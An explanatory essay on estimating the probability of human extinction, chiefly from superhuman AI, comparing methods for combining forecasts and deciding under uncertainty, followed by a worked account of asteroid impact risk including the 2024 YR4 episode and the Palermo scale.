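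Having data doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. In a 1973 experiment, people received years of past figures along with each question, such as the consumer price index for every quarter since 1962. The truth still fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would never have missed if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range.

The way researchers ask the question also affects how overconfident people appear. In another experiment, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value, and the value fell outside it 34% of the time. When people were instead given values and asked for the probability that the truth was higher, only 5% of the true values fell outside the equivalent range. People who forecast extinction are also asked for a probability, so the worst results may exaggerate how overconfident their forecasts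 are.

People can also learn to judge their own accuracy at a task they practice. In two studies, weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. All of these groups get regular feedback, which people forecasting human extinction do not.

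None of this gives a value of P(¬A) for an argument about AI, but it is a good reason not to rely on how certain the argument feels. This applies equally to someone who is 95% sure of extinction and someone who is sure of survival.

### When a tiny probability is justified

Some one-in-a-million claims are reasonable. If you say that a stranger's lottery ticket won't win the jackpot, you could fill the 27 books with the same prediction about other ticket holders and hardly ever be wrong. The blogger who defended the calculator accepted this. A tiny probability is justified when a good model shows that the event is one narrow possibility among a great many. A critic of such warnings about overconfidence pointed out that someone with a calculator could sort the first thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes and make at most one mistake, so whether great confidence is justified depends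 on the method behind it.

Extinction might also be a narrow possibility, since it happens only in those versions of the next fifty years where every last group of people dies. An objector can therefore say that the failure of an argument for safety shows only that we know less than we thought, and that not knowing how AI will turn out is no evidence that it will kill everyone. P(X|¬A) would then be tiny as well, and the answer would come from the bottom row of the table.

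The forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* makes a similar point with an example about satellites. Suppose the best estimate is that two satellites will collide. With precise tracking, the calculated chance of a collision is high. As the tracking gets worse, the calculated chance eventually falls because most of the paths that now seem possible are misses, even though the satellites are no safer. The post concludes that "uncertainty is not evidence". It also criticizes people who choose a figure like 10% because anything lower would seem overconfident, when the true figure could just as well be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The 5% the forecaster used for the risk if her argument failed is open to the same criticism.

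Several commenters saw no paradox. Space is vast, so two satellites you know nothing about probably won't collide, and a low probability of collision is correct. That seems to favor the objector, but a low starting probability is right only until there is evidence about the case at hand. Another commenter imagined a controller who is told that the tracking data make two satellites only 70% likely to be safe. He answers that they must be 99.9% safe because satellites almost never collide, and he is fired for ignoring the data.

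For AI there is some evidence, though nothing as good as tracking data. An AI with almost any goal might have a use for resources that people need to live, and humans drove many other species to extinction without intending to. If that reasoning is right, many different kinds of AI could cause human extinction. Counting possibilities can't settle the probability, because the count depends on how they are divided. About 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2016, but it would have been unreasonable to give Hillary Clinton a 1 in 150 million chance. The objector also has evidence, since the RAND team found that even enormous disasters would probably leave survivors. That is a much better reason for a low probability than the fact that extinction is one outcome among many.

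A more defensible estimate of P(X|¬A) is the probability the forecaster would give if she had never seen the argument and had only the other evidence. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction given superhuman AI run from about 0.03% to 4%. The forecasters surveyed after the 2022 tournament gave medians of 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. If the "one in a million" argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would not affect this other evidence, these figures give an overall risk of between about 0.002% and 0.3%. Even the lower end is more than ten times the argument's figure of one in a million.

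She can also look for specific ways the argument could fail. Someone who is sure that AI is too hard for human researchers to build this century might still allow a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and a 1% chance that those people would then build it. That route alone gives a 1 in 10,000 chance, a hundred times one in a million, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

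The narrow-target objection is an argument as well, so it could also be wrong. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a million when the original safety argument fails, but has a 10% chance of being flawed itself, with a 5% risk if both are. The overall risk is then

$$0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times (0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 0.05) \approx 0.025\%$$

The objection lowers the earlier answer from 0.25% to 0.025%, as a good second argument should, but that is still far above one in a million. Getting that low would take several more arguments that were unlikely to fail together.

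### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that we don't have to avoid every action just because no safety argument is certain. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say there is no plausible way it could. The world is therefore just as likely to end if you *don't* drop the pencil, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

They also say their method uses only a weak form of decision theory, so it could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. This is less convincing, because a correct formula still gives a wrong answer from a bad guess, and P(X|¬A) is usually a guess.

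Physicists made a similar joke about the Large Hadron Collider. One told a reporter that it had a minuscule chance of making dragons that would eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics had a specific reason to worry. The collider was a new kind of machine, and under some current theories it might make black holes. Superhuman AI is more like the black holes than the dragons, because people have described in some detail how it could lead to extinction. People could also die if it isn't built, for example in a pandemic that it would have stopped. But unlike with the pencil, there is no reason to expect the two risks to be exactly equal, so a forecaster has to estimate both.

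Ord and colleagues' own argument might be flawed too, and they work out what would follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion report then leads to

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$$

or one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure. With the same doubt about their method, the forecaster with the "one in a million" argument about AI would lower her answer from 0.25% to about 0.025%.

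## Averaging rival models, and the case against a single number

Someone who takes several arguments about AI seriously can end up with estimates that are thousands of times apart. Suppose a forecaster has three models of what happens if superhuman AI arrives. One puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%, another at 1% and the third at 30%. She thinks one of them is roughly right but has no idea which, so she gives each a weight of one third. To combine them, she uses the flawed-argument formula, extended to any number of models:

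$$P(X) = w_1 P(X \mid M_1) + w_2 P(X \mid M_2) + \dots + w_n P(X \mid M_n)$$

Here w₁ is her probability that model M₁ is right, and the weights add up to 1. Her answer is 10.3%, the ordinary average of 0.01%, 1% and 30%. In 3,000 futures, with 1,000 for each model, she should expect about 0, 10 and 300 extinctions, or 310 in all.

Many forecasters use the geometric mean of odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. You multiply the odds together, take the cube root if there are three of them, and turn the result back into a probability:

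$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{0.0001}{0.9999} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7}} \approx 0.0076$$

Odds of 0.0076 correspond to a probability of about 0.75%, less than a tenth of the ordinary average. Very low estimates affect the geometric mean of odds far more than they affect the ordinary average. If the lowest estimate were one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the ordinary average would still be 10.3%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.016%.

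Only 10.3% is consistent with this forecaster's weights. A probability of 0.75% would mean about 23 extinctions in the 3,000 futures, but the 1,000 futures she assigned to the 30% model already contain 300. To believe 0.75%, she would have to give that model a weight of at most 2.5%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows the inconsistency with another example, which is like a three-horse race. Each of three forecasters gives a different horse a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every horse 32.5%, so the chances add up to only 97.4%, although one of the horses must win. Scaling the numbers up to total 100% would make a horse's chance depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

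Almost all of the 10.3% comes from the 30% model, so the forecaster should think hardest about whether that model deserves a third of the weight. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, objects to people who reject every specific story of AI extinction but keep a 1% or 5% risk out of general caution. It argues that large systems can make an outcome almost impossible, just as 40 coins have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of all landing heads. The AI researcher Neel Nanda has replied that a person's thinking about a system is small-scale, however large the system is, so the person can still be wrong. For an average below 1%, the forecaster would have to give the 30% model less than 2% of the weight, and she would need a good reason to be that sure the model is wrong.

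### Pooling other people's forecasts

Combining several people's opinions is a different problem, because the opinions are evidence about the answer and none of them has to be right. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider said 1 in 10,000. With the same change, the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, so it makes more use of what the insider knows.

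It also has a good record. On 69 questions about world politics, answered by about 1,300 forecasters, it was more accurate than either the ordinary average or the median. It also beat both on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, although giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average. It tends to give more extreme answers than the ordinary average, so part of its success may be due to forecasters having been too cautious. None of these tests involved anything like human extinction.

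Sometimes both averages are wrong. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50% on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and each move to 25%. The odds against the claim are 3 to 1 given either expert's evidence and 9 to 1 given both, so the right probability is 10%, lower than either expert's estimate.

Estimates are hardest to pool when they disagree extremely. If one surveyor says a holiday cottage has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in 10 trillion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 3 million, but it would still be unsafe to sleep there. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in 10, the ordinary average is about 1%, which would make the tickets an excellent investment. The first average is too low and the second too high, and the solution in both cases is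 to ask who might be right. Either surveyor might be, but the tenth person has obviously misunderstood lotteries and should get almost no weight.

The choice of average makes a large difference to the estimates from Carlsmith, ten of his reviewers and the superforecasters. The ordinary average of their probabilities of catastrophe given arrival is about 17%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 3%. Without Thorstad's 0.00003%, those become 18% and 9%. With the geometric mean, one very confident person therefore cuts the answer by nearly two thirds. That would make sense if Thorstad knew something the others didn't, but all of them were judging the same report.

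### Sampling the steps to catastrophe

In 2022 a health economist argued that people were overestimating AI risk because they ignored how uncertain they were about each of Carlsmith's premises. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic. They assumed that AGI would be invented and gave a probability for each premise. Multiplying the typical answers together gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity.

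He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%, which he gave as his best estimate. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

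The results are skewed because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Raising one of them to 100% gives 7.8%, but lowering one to 10% gives 0.8%. Adding steps makes it more likely that at least one answer will be very low.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had 10 billion other civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but it would not be surprising to find none. The average is misleading here because the question is whether there are any aliens, not how many to expect.

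The same reasoning doesn't work when the thing being averaged is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether your risk of dying is 3% or 33%, your risk is 18%. The economist's own results rule out an overall probability of 1.6%, because about 7.6% of his artificial forecasts put the risk above 35%, and those alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%. The ordinary average of all 5,000 forecasts was 9.7%, and this is the figure to use for a decision. He accepted that the choice of average was debatable and said his main point was how widely the forecasts varied.

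Mixing people's answers also assumes that someone who is optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you mix their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several low answers. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary average from 9.7% to 17.3%. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

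The economist was right that the spread can matter even when the average is known. He gave the example of buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. The average risk of fire is 10% a year, but each house has a risk of either 1% or 50%, depending on who wired it, so a buyer should first find out who did. For AI, he thought the most useful thing to find out was whether people could contain a system that tried to take over.

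But his survey can't show that AI risk is divided like this. One person might answer 50% because he thinks the outcome depends on luck, and another because she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second person believes that we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one, but the simulation uses the same number for both. Each of its 5,000 "worlds" is a combination of survey answers, so a low product may come from one respondent's optimism about a single step.

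### How evidence changes the weights

The weights on rival models should change as evidence comes in. Each model's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the total for all the models:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, P(E \mid M_i)}{\sum_j w_j\, P(E \mid M_j)}$$

Suppose the three models give different probabilities that an AI system acting against its operators' wishes will, within five years, cause an accident that kills more than a thousand people. All the accident probabilities in this table are invented.

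| Extinction risk in the model | Starting weight | Chance of the accident | Weight if it happens | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 33% | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 33% | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% | 77% | 24% |
| **Average risk** | **10.3%** | | **23.3%** | **7.6%** |

The accident would more than double the forecaster's estimate, while five years without one would lower it by about a quarter. For simplicity, this assumes that each model's own extinction risk stays fixed. Another year of rapid progress on benchmarks wouldn't change the weights, because all three models predict it equally well.

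The need to update weights also weakens a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%, then learn something that both consider five times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives the same result whether you pool their forecasts before or after they update on the news, a property called external Bayesianity. An equally weighted ordinary average gives 22.5% if you pool first and 20.3% if you pool afterwards. But the forecaster who said 10% also gave the news a higher probability, so that forecaster should now get more weight. If you update the weights as well, pooling afterwards also gives 22.5%.

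### Whether the numbers justify anything

This arithmetic starts from estimates that may be little more than guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and that nobody has any of these for extinction by AI.

A good enough theory can support a probability estimate without past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. There is no comparable theory of AI. People have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates shaky, and the estimates have no bearing on whether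 humans would lose control.

A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't help much either, because it can hide huge overestimates of rare events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. She would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. To be 95% confident that the other forecaster would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

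They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward. A forecaster who is unsure of the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers possible, while the median might be closer to what we would call her true belief. With the three models above, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.3%. This gap is a good reason to ask forecasters for their whole range, but it doesn't make the mean an overestimate. If she gives each model a one-third chance of being right, her probability is 10.3%.

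A stronger objection is that a forecaster can't use a model to calculate the chance that the model is wrong. The weights she gives the models in the average are therefore guesses, even when each model is precise. Averaging ensures that her conclusion follows from her guesses, but it can't improve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they think governments shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, and that governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out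 to be high.

The complaint became much more common after Hubinger's post in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Narayanan and Kapoor and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, advised readers to be skeptical of the warnings. A month later the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that anyone vexed by keeping track of all the considerations can just make up a number. The estimates do vary. Scribner reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

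Shendruk adds that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That is right if the forecasters all share the same mistake, since averaging won't remove it. But someone who has to decide still needs a way to account for the forecasters' disagreement, and if she ignores them all, she is relying on her own hunch.

### Using a range

One alternative to a single number is a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the event happens. Someone with a range of 1% to 10% would buy the ticket for less than 1 penny, sell it for more than 10 pence, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

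Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends separating the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe from the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides have the same proportion of stars as the ones you have seen, your probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides, and it would disappear if you saw them.

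A single probability hides the gap between Belief and Plausibility. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief and a Plausibility of 25%. Another might have very little evidence, but three times as much against catastrophe as for it, which also gives 25%. That expert's Belief could be 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%. A policymaker would want to pay for more research in the second case. Lohn suggests asking every expert for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability.

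But these numbers are guesses too, and combining them is harder than combining probabilities. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, one popular rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such different results are an important shortcoming.

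### Deciding without a probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) applies this distinction to AI. If extinction by AI is a case of Knightian uncertainty, a decision-maker needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing its probability.

The simplest such rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It works poorly here. Suppose that slowing AI development would halve the risk of extinction but delay medicines that would have saved 2 million people. Everyone could still die with or without the slowdown, so the worst outcome is the same, and under maximin halving the risk doesn't count in favor of slowing down.

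People who use imprecise probabilities can do better by applying the rule to expected results. For each option, they calculate the expected number of deaths at every probability in the range and compare the worst figures. With a range of 0.01% to 30% and 8 billion people alive, the worst figure is 2.4 billion expected deaths for doing nothing and about 1.2 billion for the slowdown, so they would choose the slowdown. The result depends entirely on the top of the range, and adding a poorly supported model with a 60% risk would double both figures. A more permissive rule rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. This rule would allow either choice, because the slowdown is better at 30%, but at 0.01% it prevents only 400,000 expected deaths and causes 2 million.

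Supporters of single probabilities reply that any choice implies one. The slowdown prevents more deaths than it causes if the risk of extinction is above 0.05%, since half of 0.05% of 8 billion is 2 million. A government that only wants to save as many lives as possible therefore acts as if the risk is above 0.05% if it chooses the slowdown, and below 0.05% if it doesn't.

This is right, but a choice implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. The government can favor this slowdown without deciding between 1% and 10%, but it has to estimate how much the policy would change the risk, which is often just as hard. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) gives the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's argument for working on AI safety, that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected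 lives. The calculation is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, but someone still has to show that mathematicians could lower it by that much.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate can seem to justify extreme measures. If people also count everyone who might ever be born, almost any probability can seem to justify them, as in Pascal's argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If they count only people alive today, the number of lives lost to the policy still matters. If the slowdown caused 100 million deaths instead of 2 million, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction was above 2.5%. The forecaster with three equally weighted models would support it because her average is 10.3%, but would oppose it if she mistakenly used the geometric mean of 0.75%.

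## How the risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact is calculated

Estimates of the risk of extinction by asteroid start from counts of asteroids and of the craters left by past impacts, whereas superhuman AI has no past arrivals to count. Astronomers estimate how many large asteroids come near the Earth, how often objects of each size hit it, and how many they have already found and ruled out as threats. The hardest part is working out how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone.

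### Counting the asteroids

Astronomers find near-Earth asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times with survey telescopes and looking for points of light that move against the stars. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) reports 39,123 found so far, most of them small.

| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 873 | 50 | 95% |
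| Over 140 m | 11,343 | 14,000 | 45% |

NASA gives no separate count of near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across, the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the number at about four and treats the search for them as more than 99% complete.

Astronomers estimate how many asteroids are still undiscovered largely from how often their telescopes pick up ones they already know. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in a new survey are already in the catalog, the catalog is probably about 95% complete. The true figure may be a little lower, because asteroids that were hard for earlier surveys to find are also hard for the new one to find.

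Most of the sizes are estimates too. A telescope usually shows only a point of light, and a big dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, give the usual conversion:

$$D = \frac{1329 \text{ km} \times 10^{-H/5}}{\sqrt{p_V}}$$

where H is the asteroid's brightness at a standard distance (lower numbers are brighter) and p_V measures how much light it reflects. An asteroid with an H of 17.75 is about 0.95 km across if its p_V is average. It could be 1.5 km across if it is dark or 0.6 km if it is pale, so nobody can be sure which side of the 1 km line it falls on.

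### How often they hit

The Moon has no weather to wear its craters away, so it keeps a long record of impacts. Chesley and colleagues used an estimate based largely on that record to approximate how often the Earth gets hit:

$$f = 0.03 \times E^{-4/5}$$

Here f is the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E megatons of TNT. A rocky asteroid 1 km across travelling at 20 km per second releases about 65,000 megatons, more than a thousand times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. By this formula, an impact at least that powerful happens about once every 240,000 years. An asteroid 10 km across has a thousand times the energy, and impacts at least that powerful happen about once every 60 million years. The last known impact of that size was 66 million years ago, which is consistent with the formula, though a single event is only weak evidence for it.

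Ord puts the chance of an impact in an average century at 1 in 6,000 for asteroids between 1 and 10 km across and 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones. Both figures are about two and a half times lower than the formula implies, which is close agreement for a risk this small.

### What size could end humanity

NASA (2026) models an impact's blast, heat and tsunami separately from its global effects. The first three kill only people within reach of the impact, so only the global effects could kill everyone. The impact 66 million years ago burned everything within about 1,000 km, then put so much dust and soot into the air that plants died for lack of sunlight. About three quarters of all species went extinct.

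People might have survived the impact that killed the non-avian dinosaurs. Some small mammals and birds did, without the stored food, fishing boats or understanding of the event that people would have. But billions of people depend on harvests, which a much smaller impact could ruin. Chesley and colleagues list three asteroids of 1.7 to 2.2 km as having roughly the energy needed for a global catastrophe. An impact could therefore start to threaten civilization at a size of 1 or 2 km, and extinction becomes plausible at around 10 km. The probability of extinction at sizes in between is mostly a guess.

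### From an average century to the next one

A known asteroid with a well-measured orbit is no longer a matter of averages, because astronomers can calculate where it will be. The Watchers' *Milestone* (2022) reports that none of the known asteroids above 1 km has shown any risk of impact for at least a century. The remaining risk comes from those that nobody has found. For the 1–10 km range, with 5% still missing, it is

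$$\frac{1}{6{,}000} \times 5\% = \frac{1}{120{,}000}$$

per century, assuming that the missing asteroids are as dangerous on average as the others. For asteroids above 10 km, with less than 1% missing, it is below 1 in 150 million.

The reduction in risk applies only to the period the calculations cover. Eros, one of the largest near-Earth asteroids, has no chance of hitting Earth this century, but Chesley and colleagues cite an estimated impact probability of about 5% over the next few billion years.

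These are chances of a collision, whereas Ord estimates about a one in a million chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an *existential catastrophe* in the next century. He reached this figure by judgment, starting from a rough impression of the danger and adjusting it to fit the evidence. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such numbers are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude".

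We can use the collision figures to work out what he would have to believe about smaller impacts. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that any asteroid larger than 10 km would kill everyone, and they exclude comets.

| Share of 1–10 km impacts that end humanity | Risk per century | Risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 22 million |
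| 0.1% | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 130 million |
| None | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 300 million |

Asteroids arrive at a steady long-run rate, so halving the risk per century is a safe way to get the risk over fifty years. Ord's estimate of one in a million per century becomes about one in 2 million, or 0.00005%, for 2026 to 2076.

That is probably too high for extinction alone. If 12% of impacts in the 1–10 km range could end humanity, an impact that bad would happen about once every 5 million years, and there would have been around a hundred since complex life appeared some 540 million years ago. The fossil record shows only five mass extinctions in that time, from all causes. Ord's number is easier to defend as a figure for existential catastrophe, since civilization might collapse permanently after an impact that most species survived. Part of his number covers comets.

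### One in a million per century or one in a billion per year

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, citing a 2003 report by a NASA team. That is about one in 10 million per century, or one in 20 million over fifty years. Ord later gave an estimate ten times as high.

The two numbers measure different risks. The earlier one is for "large asteroid impacts" of unspecified size, while the later one is for existential catastrophe and includes comets. Ord's figures put the average rate for asteroids above 10 km at about 1 in 150 million per year, which matches neither number. One in a billion per year could be the average rate for much larger objects, roughly 20 to 30 km across. It could also be the remaining risk of extinction, if about 1% of impacts by objects 1–10 km across would kill everyone. Both numbers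 are compatible with the same astronomy, but a forecaster estimating the risk of human extinction has more reason to use the lower one.

In 2022, the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to reach a still lower estimate, about a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century. Ord's estimate is 300 times higher. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about what would kill everyone, which astronomers can't settle with telescopes.

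### What the figure leaves out

Surveys can't rule out long-period comets the way they rule out asteroids. These comets spend nearly all their time far beyond the planets, and some take millions of years to return, so the next dangerous one is probably too distant to see. They also arrive faster than asteroids. A comet 5 km across that hits at 50 km per second releases as much energy as an asteroid of about 7 km at 20 km per second, even though the comet is mostly ice.

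The crater record limits how large the risk from comets can be, because comets make craters too. Suppose comets cause a tenth of all impacts with the energy of a 10 km asteroid (a share invented for illustration). At Ord's impact rates, the risk of such a comet impact would be 1 in 15 million per century, ten times the upper limit for undiscovered asteroids of that size. Comets may now be the larger part of the danger because the search for asteroids has gone so well.

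Ord's research recommendations, listed on the EA Forum, show where he thinks the estimate is weak. He wants better models of impact winters, a better understanding of long-period comets, and short-period comets brought into the same framework as asteroids. He also recommends research on deflecting objects larger than 1 km, perhaps limited to methods that couldn't be used as weapons. Deflection would lower the risk if it worked, but someone who could steer an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it. The collision figures don't account for successful deflection or deliberate impacts.

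A mistake in the catalog could also mean that the risk is higher than estimated. But even if the searches had achieved nothing, the risk would be no higher than the average for past centuries, which for asteroids in the 1–10 km range is twenty times the current estimate.

### The case of 2024 YR4

The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth behaves very differently from the average rate of impacts. On December 27, 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit on December 22, 2032. The dates and probabilities below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (2025).

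| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% |
| January 27 | 1% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest chance of impact NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. Two European centers, working separately, calculated 2.8% and 2.3% from much the same observations.

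The estimated chance of impact rose without any change in the asteroid's path, because astronomers narrowed the range of places where it might be on the day and the Earth was still inside that range. Suppose the range is a strip 1.2 million km long, any point on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 12,000 km of it. The chance of impact is then 1%. Better observations cut the strip in half. If the Earth is still inside, it covers twice as large a share and the chance rises to 2%; otherwise the chance falls to zero. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave this explanation while the chance was still rising, and added that it would quickly drop to zero once the Earth was outside the range.

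The rise was therefore not evidence that the earlier figures were too low. In the example, a 1% chance is equally likely to become 2% or zero, which averages 1%. On February 4, two weeks before the peak, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) presented simulations of how further observations might change the chance of impact. The chance would probably fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it could exceed 20%.

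The Moon remained within the range of the asteroid's possible paths as the Earth moved out of it. The chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon was 0.8% in mid-February 2025 and 1.7% by February 24. That chance had risen to about 4% by the time the asteroid faded from view that spring, and observers didn't expect to see it again until 2028. But the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it on February 18 and 26, 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground.

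*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reproduce the calculation. Along one axis, the old prediction put the asteroid at −269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if the true value was between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A bell curve with that center and spread has 4.2% of its area between those two values, close to the 4.3% chance of impact that NASA (2026) reported. The Webb images moved the prediction to −280,610 km and cut the standard error to 720 km. The nearest edge of the impact range was then about 28 standard errors away, which makes the chance of impact effectively zero.

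The new prediction differed from the old one by only half the old standard error, so the 4.3% had been a reasonable estimate given what astronomers knew. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact on Earth for the next hundred years.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 added nothing to the risk of human extinction, even when its estimated probability of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1%, because it is too small. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 meters. An impact could have devastated a city, but an asteroid 10 km across has more than four million times the volume of 2024 YR4.

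### The Palermo scale

A 3% chance of losing a city and a one-in-a-million chance of losing civilization are hard to rank by probability alone. Astronomers use the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues proposed, to compare each possible impact with the risk that the Earth always runs:

$$PS = \log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{f \times \Delta t}\right)$$

Here p is the object's chance of hitting Earth, Δt is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the yearly rate of impacts with at least as much energy, taken from the crater formula. A score of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy before that date. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −2 means the predicted impact is a hundredth as likely as a random one, and +2 a hundred times as likely.

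*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) gives the energy of a collision with the Moon as about 6.5 megatons. An impact on the Earth would have been somewhat more powerful, but 6.5 is close enough for an example. The formula makes f about 0.0067 per year, or one such impact every 150 years. At the peak, with 7.8 years to go, the score was

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{0.031}{0.0067 \times 7.8}\right) \approx -0.2$$

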